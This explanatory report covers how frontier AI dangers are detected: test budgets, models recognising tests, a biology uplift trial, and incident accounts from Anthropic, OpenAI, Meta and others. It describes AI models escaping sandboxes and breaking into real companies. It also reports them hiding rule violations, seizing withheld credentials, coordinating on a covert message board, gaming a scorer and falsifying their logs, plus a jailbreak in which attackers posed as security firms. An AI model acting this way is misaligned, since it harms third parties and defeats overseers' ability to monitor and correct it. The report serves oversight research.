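To study elicitation, researchers can use tasks with known solutions instead of planted secrets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, let up to 12 frontier models use far more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than usual. On five of the seven tests, they also compared the results with those at a typical published budget.

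| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Enlarged budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
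| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Hacking was among the abilities that kept improving as models used more tokens. On 71 exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden code, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. These results are therefore a lower bound on the models' hacking abilities.

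Newer models usually gained more from the larger budgets and solved harder tasks with them. An evaluator who keeps the same budget will therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. This favours those who can pay for long runs, especially the developer, though the study shows that a government institute can afford them too. After release, it may also favour well-funded attackers over small outside evaluators.

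Testers with a small budget can partly make up for it with patience. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an AI agent may run into obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server. A person can clear these by hand in a few test runs, but not across hundreds of automated tests. An outside expert who works closely with a model on one difficult task may therefore see an ability that a large benchmark has missed.

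### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently from one doing real work. To measure how well models can tell the difference, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use for *EvalDetectBench*, then asked 12 models which were which.

The score measures how often a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. The weakest models scored 76%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89%. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

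The models were answering a direct question, so the scores measure how well they can recognise a test, not how often they think about being tested unprompted. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six open-weight models it examined. An evaluator who reads only the chain of thought could miss this distinction.

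Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal sense of being tested, and safety-related behaviour changed, though the size and direction varied between models. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers.

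The mere possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test can stop an outsider from reaching a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also describes a possible remedy from Hua and colleagues, who adjusted the internals of a specially trained model so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires white-box access, which outsiders rarely get for closed models.

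Test recognition therefore hampers outside evaluators with black-box access more than it hampers the developer, who can adjust the model's internals or replay real conversations, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulations. It also gives rank-and-file employees and users an advantage without extra effort, because the tasks they give a model are real rather than tests.

### Measuring danger through people

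All these experiments study the model alone, but some dangers depend on what a person can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Their paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reports the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

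Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates that occurred, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

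Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have made success more than 2.6 times as likely.

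Results were very different for biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not drawing out their full capabilities. Ordinary users make an enormous number of attempts, but this suggests that each one may reveal much less than an expert's would.

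The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which suggests that AI companies could pool money for such trials or that government institutes could run them. A frontier developer could easily pay for one alone, but an outside evaluator would normally need a sponsor, and an employee acting alone could not pay for one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund this trial and had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

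Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that long trials don't fit commercial release schedules, and recommends running one about every six months alongside the faster tests. It also describes skilled staff as harder to find than funding.

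The delay matters because the models' advice has improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including about which DNA fragments to use. Bad advice therefore held the novices back, as well as a lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already understate what a novice could do with a current model.

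## Developers' incident reports: what their own staff and systems caught

Much of the evidence about real surprises, as opposed to planted secrets, comes from developers' accounts of their own incidents. Some of these accounts include enough detail to work out who noticed first and how long it took.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be a strong model. According to the system card, early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a model back for a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. But those signs concerned the model's general abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody explicitly trained the model to hack so well, and that the skill came from broader improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

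Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never managed to turn a software flaw into a working attack by itself. In an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. The earlier results gave little warning of a jump this large, so unless Anthropic had privately forecast one, it was a capability surprise.

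The people who discovered Mythos's hacking ability at Anthropic were testing for it. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reprints the opening of a Bloomberg article about Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to test whether hackers could misuse its models. Carlini tried Mythos in February, just after it became available internally, and was staggered by what it could do. Logan Graham leads the company's Frontier Red Team, a group of 15 employees who simulate attacks. Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI* quotes Graham telling Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." The ability may have appeared earlier, during training.

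Standard tests could not measure how far the ability went. On one set of 35 hacking exercises, Mythos Preview solved all of them in each of ten attempts. So the team turned to real software, running the model many times on each project with a short request to find a security flaw. One run found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the full set of about a thousand runs cost almost $20,000.

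Other employees could see the ability too. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. But early impressions from ordinary work were not always reliable. In the first weeks of internal use, several people credited the model with a major research contribution of its own. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had written.

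The model's escape from a sandbox, a computer walled off from most of the internet, also happened in a planned test. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model did both, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The test revealed both a capability to get past containment and a propensity to take risky extra steps. The escape was limited, since the sandbox was separate from the machines that ran the model, and the model did not show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems.

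### What the 24-hour review missed

The review before internal use was less successful. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments, one of which replayed a week of real coding requests. They found that the model had become better at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and that it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. They recommended going ahead because they found no evidence of coherent harmful goals.

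The most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use. Early versions searched for login credentials that Anthropic had withheld, worked around restrictions and, in a few cases, hid what they had done. One version, asked to stop one test job, shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in all, and admits it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them.

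The behaviour was missed partly because it was rare. The model tried to hide a rule violation in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, so by the detection formula a tester needs at least 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic also explains that its automated auditor struggles to imitate the long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurs, and that restricting access to a small group reduced the variety of tasks. Outside partners in small trials also reported no serious incidents.

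A system that automatically scanned records of internal use after the fact also detected attempts to get around restrictions, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. IST takes the episode as evidence that testing before release cannot be the main way to control such models.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff had caught a related problem during training in February, when they noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It had apparently learned to write for whoever was grading it. The company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises that had caused the problem.

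In other cases, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some training exercises as faulty, for example because a model could cheat on them, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. As a result, the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Anthropic's search of its old test records

Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Staff found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all hacking tests. By the next day, they had identified the first three incidents. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

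The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so the evidence had gone unread for about three months. Once staff looked for it, they found it in about a day. None of the three victim organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the activity.

An automated system outside Anthropic came closest to detecting one of the incidents as it happened. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's staff learned from Anthropic that a frontier model under test had written the package.

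The models' written reasoning also contained warnings. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually noted that its target was real, but it continued the attack. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the company was real and stopping. That may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic later re-ran it from points in the same transcript.

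Anyone reading the reasoning as it appeared could have intervened. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk tests in real time, and for the rest it generally ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The biggest gap in monitoring was in third-party tests. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5% of transcripts, to use a hypothetical figure, it would have had a 5% chance of reviewing an incident confined to a single run, and a 30% chance of reviewing at least one of the seven runs with break-ins that it eventually found.

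Reading every transcript might not have been enough to catch all the incidents. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incident records, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews the reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated description of the internet as a simulation.

Anthropic found the fourth incident, the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, partly by chance. Staff were gathering records for an outside investigation by METR when they came across transcripts that the company's own search had missed.

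The wider search covered 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This made the search affordable, but meant that one of the company's own models assessed how badly its other models had behaved.

The models needed only basic hacking techniques, so these incidents revealed little about their capabilities. Anthropic was surprised by how far the models would go to complete an exercise, and by the open internet connection that let them do so. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

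### Meta and OpenAI

Meta was the next company to report an incident. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had gained internet access during a hacking exercise and broken into another organisation's systems. The testing company Irregular, which had also built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, had left internet access open by mistake.

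The news seems to have come from insiders first. Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Fortune (2026) and the Shepparton News both place the article before Meta's confirmation. According to Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*, Meta then said it was investigating and planned to publish a full retrospective.

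Anthropic told Irregular about its own incidents on 27 July, nine days before Meta's disclosure. That warning may have led to the discovery at Meta. A contractor that works for several developers is well placed to recognise a shared fault, because each developer sees only its own tests. But Meta could also have found the incident by searching its records after reading the other companies' reports.

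In a further incident in the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and continually uses its strongest models to test the containment. The dates of the pause don't show who noticed the access or how long the model had had it.

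### Security alerts and customer monitoring

In two other cases, the first warning came from systems that were not testing a model. One involved ROME, an AI agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. ROME was much smaller than a frontier model, but its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), gives an unusually clear account of how they noticed a problem.

A cloud firewall reportedly flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from servers that were training an AI agent. The team first treated it as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning, and when staff checked the training records, they found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used the servers to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside machine, without being instructed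 to do either.

The firewall's security alerts came before any training metric showed a problem. Training metrics mainly record whether an agent is getting better at its tasks, which can happen while it misuses the servers. The team understood the alerts only by combining the security logs with the training records. In a company where one department holds the logs and another the training records, both might have missed the cause.

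In the other case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Tangermann notes that the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate cybersecurity organisations. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 by monitoring customers' use, then spent about ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims.

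In this case, the attackers were the first to understand what the model could do. They had built the tools that let it work with little supervision, and they had no reason to tell anyone. Among the defenders, Anthropic noticed first, through its monitoring. It could also connect requests aimed at many different organisations, which no single victim could do. Such monitoring does not cover users who run powerful open-weight models on their own computers.

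### Who was first

The table leaves out Meta's incident and OpenAI's autumn pause, where it isn't clear who noticed first.

| What happened | First to notice | How long it took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | Internal evaluation team | Hours from the team's first access | Planned test |
| Mythos Preview's sandbox escape | Researcher running the test | Apparently not long | Planned test, with an unexpected email |
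| Mythos Preview's reckless actions | Automatic monitoring and staff | Within six weeks of first internal use | Monitored everyday work |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Staff searching old records | Up to about three months | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | Staff gathering records for METR | Seven months | Partly chance |
| ROME's misuse of servers | Cloud firewall | During training | Security alert |
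| AI-run espionage campaign | Monitoring of customers' use | Start of the campaign uncertain | Routine monitoring |

People running planned tests were the first to notice in two of the seven cases. Monitoring or security systems detected three, either first or at the same time as another source, and later searches of old records found the other two. In one case, the sandbox escape, an individual researcher received the first news while running a test.

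In both cases where planned testing succeeded, the testers had asked the model to demonstrate the ability they found. In most of the other cases, the model did something nobody at the company had requested. The detection formula predicts this split between suspected and unsuspected behaviour.

Evaluation teams were first to notice a larger share of the cases if the count includes only new dangerous abilities. The clearest examples are Mythos Preview's hacking, its sandbox escape and the model's role in the espionage campaign. Testers were first to notice the hacking and the escape, and the attackers were first in the espionage case.

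Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, and six of them come from Anthropic, so the pattern may partly reflect how one company works. The count also depends on how the cases are divided. If the four break-ins count as one case, for example, testers were first in two of six. More importantly, the count leaves out surprises that nobody has noticed.

### What self-reporting hides

Company reports often leave out who noticed the problem. The Mythos Preview system card mostly uses "we" and does not name the researcher who received the email. Tangermann credits the Frontier Red Team with catching the escape, but the system card does not mention the team in that passage. Using "we" can also hide disagreement. If one employee raised an alarm weeks before a manager accepted it, the published account may give only the later date.

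Reports can also lag well behind what staff know. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. This was accurate, but Mythos Preview had been in internal use since 24 February, and Carlini had begun testing it that month. Until 7 April, outsiders who relied on the March statement had an outdated idea of what the company's best model could do. Anthropic had reason to be careful about details, since describing unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

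Developers' first accounts of an incident may be too generous to the company or its models. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

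Anthropic had changed its view after running experiments. Staff re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence became unmistakable. In the later account, Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to its victim, which was not in the July report. Anthropic explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. An early report with mistakes is probably more useful than a complete one months later, but anyone who read only the first version would have underestimated what happened.

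Journalists often cannot correct such accounts because they depend on the company for the facts. The Axios article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their testing environment. Anthropic published one transcript of the incidents and withheld the others to protect the victims. Anthropic also redacted the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, although technical staff, and later some outside reviewers, could read the full text.

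A company may have reasons to exaggerate too. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview also advertised a powerful product, and sceptics accused the company of hype. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks without causing the same alarm. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, warned that Anthropic would lose credibility if the threats did not materialise.

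Anthropic offered some evidence that outsiders could eventually check. When Carlini and colleagues published their findings, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. For some of these, they published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document that does not reveal its contents. Once they release the document, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that they did not write it afterwards. Security contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, though Anthropic had hired them.

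A developer that has never looked for incidents may honestly report none, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that looked carefully and found none. Anthropic searched its old records only after another company's disclosure, and its first search missed an incident. Its agreement with METR partly addresses this problem by letting METR read transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

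## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, date by date

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in, which prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, is the best-documented case so far of who noticed what. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dated accounts, and three outside researchers have examined part of the evidence.

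The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* attributes the benchmark to a group led from the University of California, Berkeley. In each task, an agent has to turn a flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. But the sandboxes could all reach one outside program, Artifactory, which ran on OpenAI's servers and let agents install software packages.

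The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it never intended to release the research model and that only a small number of staff used it. Users and most employees therefore had no chance to notice what the research model could do.

### Signals inside OpenAI, May to July

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and Artifactory became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. On 26 May, agents first used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet without permission.

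At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest human observation in either company's account. OpenAI does not name the team, say whether its job was to test for dangerous capabilities, or explain what it did with the information.

The next signal came on Saturday 27 June, when a security monitoring tool reported that something inside the research network was probing other computers for openings. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

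That advice is more understandable than it seems in hindsight. ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so a security alert during a run can look like a sign that the test is working. The activity did come from a test, but the agents had already gone well beyond what the test allowed. The day before, they had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It is unclear whether the responders knew this.

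Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable. On Sunday 5 July, responders investigated the outage and found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. They took Artifactory offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

This time staff acted, but only to repair a piece of software, and the rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied about its models. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed.

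OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the repair held for about a day of testing at most. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

### The day Hugging Face noticed

Some agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server. By the next day, they had administrator access to several groups of the company's computers. They then copied private code and some private data.

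Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". The company later published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary of that account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Staff must have detected the intrusion by then, and "earlier this week" rules out the weekend if the week starts on Monday. Based on the two accounts, the date of detection is almost certainly 13 July, between 43 and 58 hours after the first leak.

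Hugging Face's software probably had the evidence sooner. The company uses language models to sort its security signals, and says this system flagged the attack by connecting several signals. Hatagale reports that the system connected the signals but did not rate the alert serious enough to page the on-call team. According to noze's summary, the signals were never connected while the attack was running. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Hatagale's account better. The company's listed fixes include paging someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which suggests that a weekend alert had waited for people to return to work.

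On 16 July, three days after detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack and that it did not know which model was behind it. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The victim was therefore the first to warn both the public and the authorities.

To understand the attack, Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. A victim without the equipment to run such a model might have taken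 much longer to understand the attack.

### How OpenAI traced the attack to its own models

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco). It concerned unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. By then, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research servers. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

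On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two while dealing with an intruder in its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for that intrusion.

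Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, although it is not clear when staff found the name or realised whose server it was. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the events within a day of sharing what they knew. They might have done so three days sooner if OpenAI had described the July outage when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but OpenAI had no reason at that point to think the events were related.

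When OpenAI first disclosed its role on 21 July, it credited its own security team with discovering the activity (OpenAI, 2026). This was accurate about the alert of 19 July, but OpenAI left out the observation in late May, the alert of 27 June and the takeover found on 5 July. A reader would have concluded that OpenAI had seen nothing until after the attack.

OpenAI released further details slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 29 July, Forlini was still asking when OpenAI had realised that its models were responsible. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI described what the agents had done in May, but Willison's timeline of the talk mentions no employee who saw it at the time. The late-May observation appears in the two documents that OpenAI published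 on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

### First to observe, understand, act and disclose

The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first took confidential information from Hugging Face. The date of the first observation is approximate.

| Date | Who | What they saw or did | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | 46 before |
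| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Traced an alert to a test and advised against stopping it | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | Found the takeover of Artifactory and shut it down | 6 before |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion and cut off the agents | 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Told the public, without knowing the source | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Received an alert and began stopping the tests | 8 after |
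| 20 July | Both companies | Connected the two investigations | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public that its models were responsible | 10 after |

OpenAI's staff were the first to notice, about 48 days before anyone at Hugging Face. They made the first attempt to stop the agents, on 5 July, but it failed. Hugging Face was the first to act effectively and to disclose the incident.

It is harder to say who first understood the danger. The responders on 27 June understood how the agents were communicating, but apparently not how dangerous this was. By 16 July, Hugging Face recognised that an AI system could break into a real company without human direction. OpenAI could not say which models had done it until 20 July, about eight weeks after the first observation. Disclosure followed a day later.

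All three of OpenAI's alerts came from tools that monitor computers and networks, as did the first warning in the ROME case, which came from a firewall. All three also came at weekends, so on-call responders probably dealt with them first, rather than the staff who knew the models best.

The test results gave little sign of the attack on Hugging Face, because it did not improve the agents' scores. The agents' written reasoning revealed much more. Some wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and refused to join in, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read such reasoning during many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it had not turned them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be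 too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine how the agents had behaved. On 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. The three had planned one two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions and run more experiments, then to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

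The three had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, including their raw chains of thought. This was too much to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models, so at least part of the analysis apparently ran on models made by the company under investigation. They also warn that their data left out a small part of the relevant activity.

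They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% took part soon after they encountered it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help their peers.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's first statement had instead described the models as looking for test solutions. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had been given could not produce a working attack. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. As far as the researchers understand, OpenAI had never set up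 such a check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

The agents therefore also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both findings can be true if the researchers worked from different records than the monitors do. If they worked from the same records, a log of actions could mislead someone who reads nothing else. The researchers saw little sign that agents wanted to falsify their chains of thought, so these are the better evidence for now.

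By the end of the period, 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the board. If the total was between 20,000 and 90,000, that is between 1.3% and 6% of them. By the detection formula, a random sample of between 50 and 225 transcripts, depending on the total, would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of these agents. The sample would have had to be larger on 8 July, when only a few dozen agents had found the board. Each transcript was also extremely long. Even so, the obstacle was that nobody was reading the transcripts, not that the behaviour was too rare to find.

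The unexpected capability was what hundreds of agents could achieve together when OpenAI believed it had isolated them. OpenAI already knew that its models could hack, because the test measured hacking. It had also trained the research model to work with other agents when the model had a tool for doing so. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it worked. A test that scores each agent separately cannot measure what a group can achieve. Forlini reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that models are now so capable in so many ways that people can lose track of any one of them.

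### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI set the investigation's terms, and some of them make it a weaker check on the company. OpenAI defined the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the late-May observation and the alert of 19 July. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, so the researchers had to paraphrase or drop the rest.

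OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

In the investigation's favour, METR took no payment beyond the credits, and the report states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the text says so. The researchers also published findings that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of the agents' motive and the falsified records. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only an endorsement.

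The terms therefore matter more for questions about OpenAI's staff than for the findings about the agents, for which the researchers had a great deal of raw evidence. The company's own investigation and its plans for improvement were outside the scope, and the researchers did not see its technical report before publication. They could not confirm who at OpenAI knew what, or when, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

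### A missed signal or a suppressed finding

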